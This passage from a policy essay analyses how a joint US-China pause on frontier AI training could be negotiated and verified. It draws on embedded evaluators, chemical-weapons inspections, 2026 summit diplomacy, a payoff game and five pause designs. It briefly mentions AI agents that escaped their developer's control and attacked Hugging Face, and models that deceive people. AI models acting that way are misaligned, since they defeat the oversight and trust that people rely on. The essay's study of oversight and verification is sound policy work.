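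METR's position is stronger because it takes no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Donors and public bodies support it. But METR depends on the laboratories for access, and an evaluator who publishes a harsh report could lose the next invitation to another evaluator. Critics quoted in the same article compare private AI auditors to accounting firms with conflicts of interest and want states to regulate the laboratories instead.

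Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors act for a public authority, and a bank cannot send them home when it dislikes their conclusions. Embedded evaluators lack that authority and protection. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. A small team can find real problems in the areas it examines, but its lack of findings about other areas is not evidence that they are safe.

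A law could deal with much of this by charging every frontier laboratory a fee, letting a public body assign the evaluators, and forbidding companies to remove them without that body's consent. Six people would also achieve more if their task were narrower. Checking that a laboratory had not started a large training run takes fewer staff than judging everything its models might do.

The laboratories' main worry is that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that measures under discussion included having laboratory employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but make it harder to compare laboratories, and that comparison is what their competitors most want. An evaluation organisation could assign a separate team to each company and let the teams exchange only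 scores on a common scale.

Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A state intelligence service would be far more capable, and would have more reason to attack an organisation that held material from every leading laboratory. Evaluators should therefore keep as little as possible on their own systems and examine the most sensitive records on the laboratory's premises.

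Foreign inspectors pose a harder problem because a rival government might send them partly to learn about the laboratory's research. An American laboratory might let an American non-profit read its research plans but would never show them to a Chinese official. To verify a pause, the official may only need to confirm a few facts about computing, in a place and by a method that both sides had agreed in advance. Chemical companies and governments solved a similar problem more than thirty years ago.

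### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans an entire class of weapons. It also opens civilian factories to international inspectors, because many ordinary chemicals can be used to make poison gas. Companies worried that inspectors would learn their manufacturing processes.

Industry helped to design the solution. Trade associations advised the negotiators during the 1980s, and company representatives met officials from many governments at a conference in Canberra in 1989. From the late 1980s, governments held trial inspections at working plants with the companies' cooperation. Both sides learned from these trials which records inspectors needed and which ones companies could keep confidential, years before anyone had to accept a binding rule.

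The Convention provides for managed access in the most sensitive inspections. The host may put away confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals relevant to the treaty. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of rooms at random instead of searching them all. If the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way.

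A confidentiality annex governs the information that leaves the site. The inspecting organisation may ask only for the minimum it needs, and its staff see confidential material only if their work requires it. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organisation. Staff who commit a serious breach can lose their immunity from prosecution. A special commission hears disputes between a state and the organisation.

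Much of this could be adapted to a pause. A laboratory could hide its model architecture and research notes while inspectors picked training jobs at random from a complete list. Agreed software on the laboratory's own machines could then report whether each selected job had stayed below the limit. Anthropic's terms for METR already resemble managed access, since some material is off limits and the company can redact. They would be closer to it if Anthropic also had to give METR another way to answer any question that a restriction left open.

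Inspecting an AI laboratory without exposing its secrets is harder than inspecting a chemical factory. A chemist can test a sample for a banned substance without learning how the factory makes its legal products. No equally simple test shows that a model is dangerous, and investigating the cause of the danger may require the training details that the laboratory wants to protect. Managed access therefore suits evidence of compliance better than evidence of danger.

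A leak from an AI laboratory would also do more harm than one from a chemical plant. Someone who steals a chemical process still has to build a factory, but someone who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Inspectors of a pause should therefore have no way to take weights off the premises, even if they have signed secrecy agreements.

Frontier laboratories would also have much more reason than chemical firms did to use confidentiality as an excuse for withholding evidence. By the 1980s most chemical firms made no money from poison gas, and inspections offered them a way to clear their name. A pause would stop the work that laboratories hope will drive their growth. A treaty would therefore need someone other than the laboratory to decide which secrets deserved protection.

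The Convention's strongest tool is the right of any member to request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but no member used it in the treaty's first twenty-five years. Governments may fear making an accusation that inspectors fail to confirm, or prompting one in return. A pause that relied on accusations would have the same weakness, so verification should rely mainly on routine inspections.

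The laboratories could start copying the trial inspections now. An American laboratory could invite officials from a friendly country to act as Chinese inspectors and try to establish whether it had stopped a particular training run. Its own security staff could record every secret the visitors learned. A Chinese laboratory could hold the same exercise, and the two governments could then tell each other which methods worked without revealing anything the visitors had seen.

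## Finding terms that Washington and Beijing both prefer to racing

Neither the United States nor China would let foreign inspectors into its laboratories unless it had already decided that a joint pause would leave it better off. So far neither government has accepted even a slowdown. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to discuss the dangers of AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people involved in major military decisions, but none of these commitments limits which models a laboratory may train.

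### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but only China treated it as a formal result of the May summit in Beijing. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to the government dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had said much the same on television five days earlier. The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that he spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths, but not AI.

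Both governments also said they wanted a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two official accounts and finds that the governments meant different things by this. Washington wanted to keep trade disputes manageable. Beijing also wanted competition kept within "proper limits" and respect for its "core interests", above all Taiwan, which the White House fact sheet did not mention. By September the Chinese wording had become "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained that respect covers territorial integrity, each country's social system and core interests, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Beijing could therefore argue that an American arms sale to Taiwan had broken the understanding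 behind the AI talks.

The Washington summit in September produced two main measures on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

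The White House announced the same dialogue and channel but added that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI". This disagreement is harmless, but a similar one over the meaning of "training run" could ruin a pause.

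It is also unclear which incidents either government would have to report. Bessent has suggested the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The attack on Hugging Face involved agents that their developer had failed to control, but the victim was an American company. Nothing published so far shows whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about it.

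In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned against illusions about their differences. Shared testing would contribute more to a pause than anything else on the 2026 agenda, because a limit based on dangerous capabilities needs a test that both governments trust.

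Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These rules differ, since the second would let AI act autonomously in minor ones. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement. In the Chinese account, Xi asked for cooperation to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording is broader than Bessent's and contains no specific commitment. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

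By early December neither government had published results from the November exchange on AI, and it is unclear whether experts met separately or the subject came up only at the summit. The incident channel had not advanced much either. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides have agreed in principle to explore it, but that its scope and operation are still unclear.

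### What Washington wants

Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", and that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but not regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). These remarks leave room for testing rules and warnings. A pause would be much harder for Trump to accept, because stopping the next models would lower the value of the companies building them.

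Bessent, who leads the talks with China, thinks the United States must stay ahead to be safe. He says AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and the best defence is for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier". This is a good argument against an American pause that China does not join, but a weaker one against a joint pause, because Chinese models would stop improving too and American defenders could keep using the models they have. Defenders might still need better tools against attackers who find new uses for old models, so a pause could allow narrow work on cyber defence.

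In May Bessent also said he did not think there would be discussions with China if China were leading. He planned to put "U.S. values" into the rules and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Beijing would be unlikely to sign a text presented that way, even if it agreed with every clause.

The administration is willing to restrict AI when it sees a threat to national security. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then withdrew both models from every customer, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Washington can therefore interrupt the use of a frontier model within days. But the order was meant to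 keep the models from foreigners, and it did not stop Anthropic from building better ones.

American officials are divided over chips. Bessent had spoken openly of differences between the Treasury and Commerce departments but played them down after Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026), Andrew Harding of the conservative Heritage Foundation wanted Trump to preserve American "strategic leverage" at the September summit. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by three analysts at the liberal Center for American Progress, recommended that the two countries use the same meeting to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

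The new Congress could push for both chip controls and a pause on AI development when it meets in January. After the Republican losses in the midterm elections, Democrats are signalling that they will press for strict chip controls, an analyst says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". A Democrat could consistently support both policies, but Beijing would see the chip controls first.

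### What Beijing wants

Chinese leaders have spoken about losing control of AI more directly than Trump has. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. In July 2026, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". China's UN ambassador told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments".

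MIRI, which wants a halt, collected the most encouraging statements it could find, but none of the officials quoted offers to stop training. A stop button could mean a pause on frontier AI, but it could equally mean an emergency switch on a single system. American negotiators should ask which one Beijing means.

Some Chinese scientists go further than the officials. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter and has said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists, warns of "existential risks" from models that deceive people. Both help lead China's AI safety institute, founded in 2025, so they have access to officials, though probably not decisive influence.

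Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai were much more skeptical of Anthropic's June offer. They argued that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily, and that a pause organised by companies could become a rhetorical tool in the rivalry between states. They also noted that eight American technology firms had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, and that Anthropic had reportedly sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. An official in Beijing who read this could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic was proposing a safety measure or helping Washington stay ahead.

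The Fudan scholars are less convincing when they argue that a pause would fail because thousands of start-ups and academic groups work on AI. Very few of these can afford a frontier training run. Their doubts about whether states would agree are harder to answer.

China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This lets Beijing speak for poorer countries while it bargains with Washington in private. Liu thinks Xi wants recognition from the relationship, and time to strengthen his position. A joint pause could give him both. It would stop the American lead from growing and require the United States to treat China as an equal party, but it would also keep China behind for as long as it lasted.

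Each side attributes the talks to the other's weakness. Bessent says they are possible because the United States leads in AI. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for them because it fears China is gaining the upper hand. A government that believes its rival is negotiating out of weakness will usually wait for a better offer.

### A worked example

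A simple game shows when two governments that dislike racing would race anyway. Suppose each must choose between pausing and racing without seeing the other's choice. If there is no catastrophe, each gets 70 points when both pause and 60 when both race. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If there is a catastrophe, each gets −300, whoever caused it.

These numbers are invented. Suppose also that a joint pause carries no risk of catastrophe, while the risk is 5% if one side races and 8% if both do. Racing alone is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 300 = 80. The table gives the other results, along with those for risks of 10% and 15%.

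| What happens | No catastrophe | Average at risks of 5% and 8% | Average at risks of 10% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| This country races alone | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| This country pauses alone | 20 | 4 | −12 |
| Both race | 60 | 31.2 | 6 |

At the lower risks, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival pauses, racing yields 80 instead of 70, and if its rival races, racing yields 31.2 instead of 4. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 31.2, although both would prefer the 70 they would get if both paused.

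At the higher risks, a country no longer gains by cheating on a pause, because racing alone yields only 60. But if its rival races, it still does better by racing too, since 6 is better than −12. This is an assurance game, in which each side will cooperate if it trusts the other to do so. With these numbers, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 64% likely to pause too. A leader who is terrified of AI and wants a pause could therefore still race because he doubts that the other leader will pause.

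Inspections can change the result even at the lower risks. Suppose cheating has a chance *d* of being discovered, and the other country then starts racing too, so each gets 31.2. Cheating is now worth 80 − 48.8*d* on average. This falls to 70 when *d* is about 20.5%, so a detection chance of about 21% removes the temptation.

That figure is encouragingly low, but it assumes that inspectors catch the cheating party before it has gained much. If they caught it so late that it still ended up with 65 points, the chance of detection would have to exceed 67%. Speed therefore matters as much as thoroughness, whatever means of detection the parties choose.

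### Why disagreement about risk matters most

In this game, a government has no incentive to cheat if it believes that a single racer creates a catastrophe risk above 7.5%. Raising the prize for racing alone from 100 to 105 raises that threshold only to about 8.6%. Experts' published estimates of the risk from advanced AI vary far more, from almost zero to well over half. Whether a government would keep to a pause therefore depends much more on whose estimate it believes than on the exact value of winning.

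The two governments can also disagree about the risks, and one optimistic government is enough to prevent a deal. Suppose Beijing accepts the higher risk estimates in the table and Washington the lower ones. Beijing would keep to a pause if it trusted Washington to do the same. But without inspections, Washington would be tempted to cheat, and Beijing would know it, so both would race even though Beijing wanted a pause.

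Inspections can make up for some of this disagreement. A government that sees no risk at all would need to face a 75% chance of being caught cheating, compared with 21% for one that accepts the lower risk estimates. Even then, inspections work only if the government prefers a joint pause to a race. If Trump believed that AI was safe and that a pause would destroy trillions of dollars, no inspection regime would make him want one. Washington and Beijing would first have to agree more closely on the danger, which is another reason to value the exchange on testing that Bessent described.

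Published models of AI races reach different conclusions, largely because they start from different assumptions. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams that each decide how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. In this model, extra teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can information about who is ahead, because teams that know they are close have more reason to give up safety.

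Their teams cannot agree to stop, so the result is not evidence against inspections that enforce a pause. It does suggest that Washington and Beijing should be careful about what they share before they agree on a limit. Methods for finding dangerous behaviour would help both, but a precise ranking of their best unreleased models could speed up the race.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman are more hopeful in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. A race would then increase the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, so both states should prefer restraint if they can trust each other. This situation resembles the high-risk column of the table. The conclusion follows only if governments accept the premises, and Trump's remark about winning suggests that he believes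 in the advantage but not the danger.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to use cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominance. In the worked game, this threat would reduce the value of racing alone and might restrain both countries without a treaty. But a government that misread a rival's data centre could start a war. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are, VOA reports.

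### The commitment problem and the American lead

Two governments can agree about the risk and still fail to reach a deal if neither can trust the other's future behaviour. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is so destructive that some peaceful bargain would leave both better off. Part of his answer is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody can make it keep the promise. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight before it loses its advantage.

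The leading country has the most to fear from such a shift during a pause. Trump says that the United States leads "by a lot". Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Open models, many of them Chinese, may be even closer to the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed it by about three months on average, though that gap may have changed since.

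Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and both countries stop large training runs for a year. Chinese engineers could use the year to study published methods, improve their software and build more chips. If they caught up, Washington would have given up its lead for a delay, and Beijing could demand better terms for continuing the pause. Beijing might sincerely promise not to do so, but Washington could not hold it to that promise.

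Beijing has the opposite worry. American companies have far more computing power, so they could move ahead faster once the pause ended. If Washington could choose the end date, it could prepare during the pause and resume when China was least ready.

An unequal lead also changes what each side will accept. In a variant of the worked game, the United States expects 80 points and China 40 if both race without a catastrophe, instead of 60 each. If Washington thinks the risk of catastrophe when both race is 2%, racing is worth 72.4 to it, slightly more than the 70 it would get from a pause. If Beijing thinks the risk is 8%, racing is worth 12.8 to it. Washington would refuse an equal pause, but Beijing would gain so much from one that it could offer a small concession. If that concession were worth more than 2.4 points to Washington, both would prefer the pause to racing.

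The difficulty is that Beijing would have to keep making concessions after Washington had stopped, and either could later change its mind. Negotiators can reduce the problem by limiting how much changes at once. They could restrict research computing and new chips as well as the largest training runs, so that neither side gains much ground during the pause. They could also have the agreement renewed every six months, require several months' notice before anyone resumes, and schedule concessions in instalments.

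Relations between Washington and Beijing now depend heavily on Trump and Xi. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem." But Trump has about two years left in office, and a promise that ends with his term is worth little to Beijing in a ten-year pause. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in The Straits Times, says summits become valuable when they build institutions that reduce the need for presidents to settle every dispute. The next president could still abandon a treaty approved by the Senate, but that would be harder than abandoning a personal understanding.

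### Are chip controls leverage or proof of bad faith?

Supporters of American chip controls see them as a reason for China to negotiate. If Chinese laboratories cannot buy enough advanced chips, Beijing expects to lose a race and should find a joint pause more attractive. On this view, Washington should relax the controls only as part of a deal, because China would have less need for an agreement and be better able to race if it already had the chips.

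Opponents reply that a deal needs trust as well as pressure, and that Washington already has plenty of ways to pressure China. Washington introduced the controls to keep its lead, without offering to lift them in return for a pause. Chinese officials can therefore read each new restriction as evidence that the United States wants to hold China back, whatever China does about safety.

The events of November 2026 do not fully fit either account. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day but did not cancel the summit, and afterwards called the discussions "positive and constructive". New controls evidently do not end all cooperation, at least while Xi hopes that Trump will restrain the rest of his government.

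The controls also do not seem to have won any Chinese concessions on AI safety. Pressure works as leverage only if the other side knows what it must do to end it, and Washington has not said what China must do. After Shenzhen, Bessent talked about putting the proper restrictions in place but did not link them to China's conduct on safety. For now the controls are a way to compete, and they would become leverage for a pause only if Washington offered to relax them in exchange for one.

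They may also be losing value. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for it as China builds its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, China would still value access to better American chips, but not permission to buy more H200s. The Chinese commentators in Asia Times argue that further controls will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. To the extent that this happens, Washington has a reason to bargain soon.

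Controls also make racing less attractive to Beijing and more attractive to Washington, because they reduce China's chance of winning. An American president who became confident that China could not catch up would see less need for a pause. This is perhaps the strongest reason to doubt that ever tighter controls lead naturally to an agreement.

A reasonable policy would keep the main controls until there is a deal, state publicly what would lead Washington to relax them, and avoid surprise restrictions just before a meeting. It would also distinguish between selling chips and renting them. A chip delivered to China stays there if the pause collapses, whereas a Chinese company that rents computing time in a third country can lose access within hours, and the data centre's owner can monitor how much it uses. Rented computing is therefore the better offer, but the restrictions of 16 November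 cut it off.

### What each side could trade

The May summit showed that each government wants things the other controls. The Standard (2026) reported that Trump left Beijing without an official solution to the rare earth shortage or any sign of a breakthrough on chip sales. The White House announced that China would address American concerns about rare earths, but Chinese state media did not mention the subject in two days of coverage. A trade that supported a pause would need clearer terms.

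| Offer | Value to the other side | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **From Washington:** rented computing for approved uses | Chinese firms can serve customers without owning restricted chips | Congress may see it as a gift to a rival |
| **From Washington:** no new chip controls during the pause | Chinese firms can plan ahead | Several departments would have to comply |
| **From Washington:** security flaws found by American models | China can protect its banks and power grids | The warnings may reveal what the models can do |
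| **From Washington:** joint drafting and a role for the UN | Recognition as an equal | Trump opposes "globalist regulation" |
| **From Beijing:** steady exports of rare earths and other critical minerals | American factories avoid shortages | Beijing gives up its best means of retaliation |
| **From Beijing:** no new frontier models for download | Attackers and third countries get no new ones | Chinese developers rely on open models to win users |
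| **From Beijing:** action against theft of American AI technology | American firms keep more of their lead | Beijing would have to accept that the problem exists |
| **From Beijing:** early access for inspectors | Washington can tell whether China has stopped | Officials will fear spying |

The easiest offers to combine are those that either side can withdraw quickly. Washington could supply rented computing power month by month while Beijing kept exporting minerals, and each could stop if the other resumed a forbidden training run. That would give both a continuing reason to comply. The computing power and the minerals would not have to be equal in value, as long as each government preferred the whole arrangement to a race.

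Warnings about security flaws would be a good early offer because they can help both countries. The US Treasury has already worked with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses that models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find. Some of the same software probably runs in Chinese banks. Washington could tell Beijing about a flaw once American firms had repaired it, without handing over the model.

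Beijing's most useful concession might be to stop its developers from publishing new open models near the limit. American companies would have to accept the same rule, and Beijing would probably want something in return for the developers who lost users. It could ask for access to foreign markets for their existing models, which many Western governments distrust.

Negotiators should keep Taiwan out of the exchange. Beijing calls it the most important issue in the relationship, and an American president who appeared to trade Taiwan's security for an AI agreement would probably lose domestic support for both the concession and the agreement. Neither side can keep Taiwan from affecting the relationship, but they could agree that disputes over it would not suspend inspections or the incident channel.

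The minerals trade will give an early sign of how long such bargains can last. Beijing suspended its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until late November, and the wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If the two governments cannot renew a truce that both of their economies need, they are unlikely to exchange minerals for computing to support a pause.

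## Writing a pause that can be checked

An inspector cannot tell whether a laboratory has "paused" until somebody defines the word, and the definition determines what the inspector has to look for. A halt to gallium shipments is easier to check, because a customs officer can see whether a shipment has left port.

The drafter first defines what must stop, which could be chip production, large training runs, a line of research or one use of a finished model. The drafter then sets how long the pause lasts and what triggers it, which can be a date or an event such as a failed test. Exemptions let hospitals and banks keep using the models they already have, but each one makes cheating easier to hide, because a forbidden training run can look like permitted work. The rest of the agreement covers proof of compliance, penalties and the conditions for resuming.

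These choices differ widely across five published designs. MIRI's draft treaty caps training compute. The hardwired plan by Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues ends the production of chips that can train new models. Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing begins when a model fails a test. Amodei would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before each new model helps build its successor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants limits tied partly to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

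| Choice | MIRI draft | Hardwired pause | Coordinated pausing | Waiting period | OpenAI's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Frontier training, and production of chips for it | Work on the failed model and similar ones | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Development past an agreed limit |
| Trigger | The agreement takes effect | The agreement takes effect | A failed capability test | Each new frontier model | A model reaches the limit |
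| Length | Possibly decades | About ten years | As long as the investigation takes | 60 to 90 days | No fixed term |
| Exempt | Existing models, small runs, narrow AI | Approved models, declared research | Models unlike the failed one | Older models, other uses | Work below the limit |
| Proof | Chip register, inspections, interviews | Chip census, factory controls | Tests, whistleblowers, auditors | Company records, embedded evaluators | Perplexity and other measurements |
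| Breach | Diplomacy, sanctions, then disruption | Loss of future cooperation | Public pressure, or legal penalties | Left to legislation | Not stated |
| End | Proven safety methods and controls on misuse | The term runs out | The model meets safety thresholds | The wait runs out | A milestone in monitoring AI |

Only the MIRI draft and the hardwired plan would stop the whole frontier at once. The waiting period is a form of pacing, and coordinated pausing would begin only if a model failed.

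### Compute limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under the draft, nobody could train it again, though anyone could keep using existing copies.

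An inspector calculates a run's compute by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a large run typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. If Fithian is right that GPT-6 Astra needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, the run would have used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the H100's speed, which is 500 times MIRI's upper limit. Astra's chips were probably faster, which would make the total higher.

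The text also has to define a single training run. A laboratory could train a model to just below the limit, save the weights and call the next stage a new run. It could also spend most of its computing on generating training data with an older model. The total for a run should therefore include the computing used at every stage of training the weights and the computing used to produce their training data.

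Similar arithmetic explains the draft's rule that nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running day and night, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but take almost five years to reach 10²⁴. A university department could keep its own machine, but a forbidden run on it would be too slow to be of much use.

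Member states would have to track new chips, find existing ones, and move large groups of the existing chips into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues reject registering only new chips, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding some. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips might later do some of this checking.

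Better algorithms can improve a model without more computing power, so the draft also forbids research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Specialised AI, such as the software in self-driving cars, stays legal. Inspectors would check medium-sized training runs against a list of approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

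The conditions for ending the pause are less precise than the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a strong field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI pursue the aims its developers intend) with years of success, an established consensus that its methods work, and controls on misuse. The parties could argue for years about what counts as "strong" or "established", and either great power could prolong the pause by refusing to agree that the conditions had been met.

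### The hardwired pause

The hardwired plan relies on a physical difference between training a model and using it. To train a model, a chip must work backwards through its calculations to find how each weight should change, then store the new values. To answer a question, it only has to run the calculations forwards. Engineers can build the weights of one approved model permanently into a chip's circuits so that they can't be updated. Such chips already exist, as Fithian, Holliday and a colleague write in Mint, but they have limited appeal while new models keep replacing old ones, so a pause would make them a better investment.

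Governments would enforce the change at the factories. Each of ASML's most advanced machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes when shipped, so equipping a secret factory with them would be hard. Some chips that can train models could remain in internationally governed research centres, where scientists would declare their work and let others see it.

The plan fails without a fairly complete census of existing chips. Fithian told Nautilus that expensive chips leave long paper trails, partly because American firms report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions. That is reassuring about private companies, but much less so about a government that wants to hide its purchases.

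Inference-only chips could also help a party cheat. After pre-training, laboratories improve many models by having them attempt tasks repeatedly and adjusting the weights according to which attempts succeeded. Inference-only chips could generate the attempts while a smaller, hidden stock of older training chips adjusted the weights. They could also run AI agents that look for better training methods. Holliday is right that inference-only chips could not train a successor by themselves, but they would make each hidden training chip more useful.

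The three authors concede that under the plan, the companies whose models were approved could become privileged monopolists unless regulators limited what they charged. A flaw in a model would also be awkward to fix if its weights were built into the hardware, because the chip's owner might have to wait for a new chip instead of getting a software update overnight.

### Stopping after a failed test

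*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a pause that starts only when a test gives evidence that a model is dangerous. The developer would then stop training, isolate the model, restrict access to similar models already on sale and hold back related research. Rivals would also restrict access to their own similar models.

The scheme requires little of anyone until something goes wrong, which probably explains much of its appeal. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is easy to agree with while "sufficiently" is undefined. Alaga and Schuett don't specify what score counts as failure or how similar a rival's model must be before the rival has to stop. If an OpenAI model failed a hacking test, Google could say that its own model had a different design, and OpenAI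 could reply that the two had used similar amounts of compute.

Because nobody can recall a published model, participants would have to keep their frontier models closed from the start. That would hurt many Chinese developers even if no model ever failed.

When Alaga and Schuett wrote their paper, outside testers had examined GPT-4 and two versions of Claude and concluded that none had the dangerous capabilities they were looking for. Laboratories have since built models that break into real companies' systems, but if one laboratory finds dangerous capabilities in its model, the others still don't have to stop. A laboratory also has a reason to write an easy test or run it late if it expects a failed test to halt its own work.

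### Making a new model wait

Under Amodei's waiting period, a laboratory could still train a new frontier model but could not use it to improve the capabilities of later ones for 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait. It also reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

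The wait is a safeguard against AI speeding up AI development, which has not fully happened yet. Suppose AI could do all the work of building its successor in 30 days, and work on each successor could not begin until the latest model was available to help. Without a wait, there would be about 12 generations of models a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about eight, and a 90-day wait to three. If people still needed six months to build each model, a 14-day wait would make almost no difference.

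It would also have gaps. A laboratory could continue the research with older models during the wait. It could also describe a large improvement as an update to an existing model, or use a half-trained version before the wait began. The law would therefore have to define what counts as a new model and when the wait starts. Checking compliance would require internal records of which model wrote which code, so it would depend heavily on evaluators inside the laboratory.

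According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI objects that the waits are too short and that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". That seems right about the waiting period alone, but Amodei also wants checkpoints. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* explains that a model that reached a defined level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go on sale. A checkpoint has no time limit, so it could hold a company back for much longer than 90 days.

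### Limits based on perplexity

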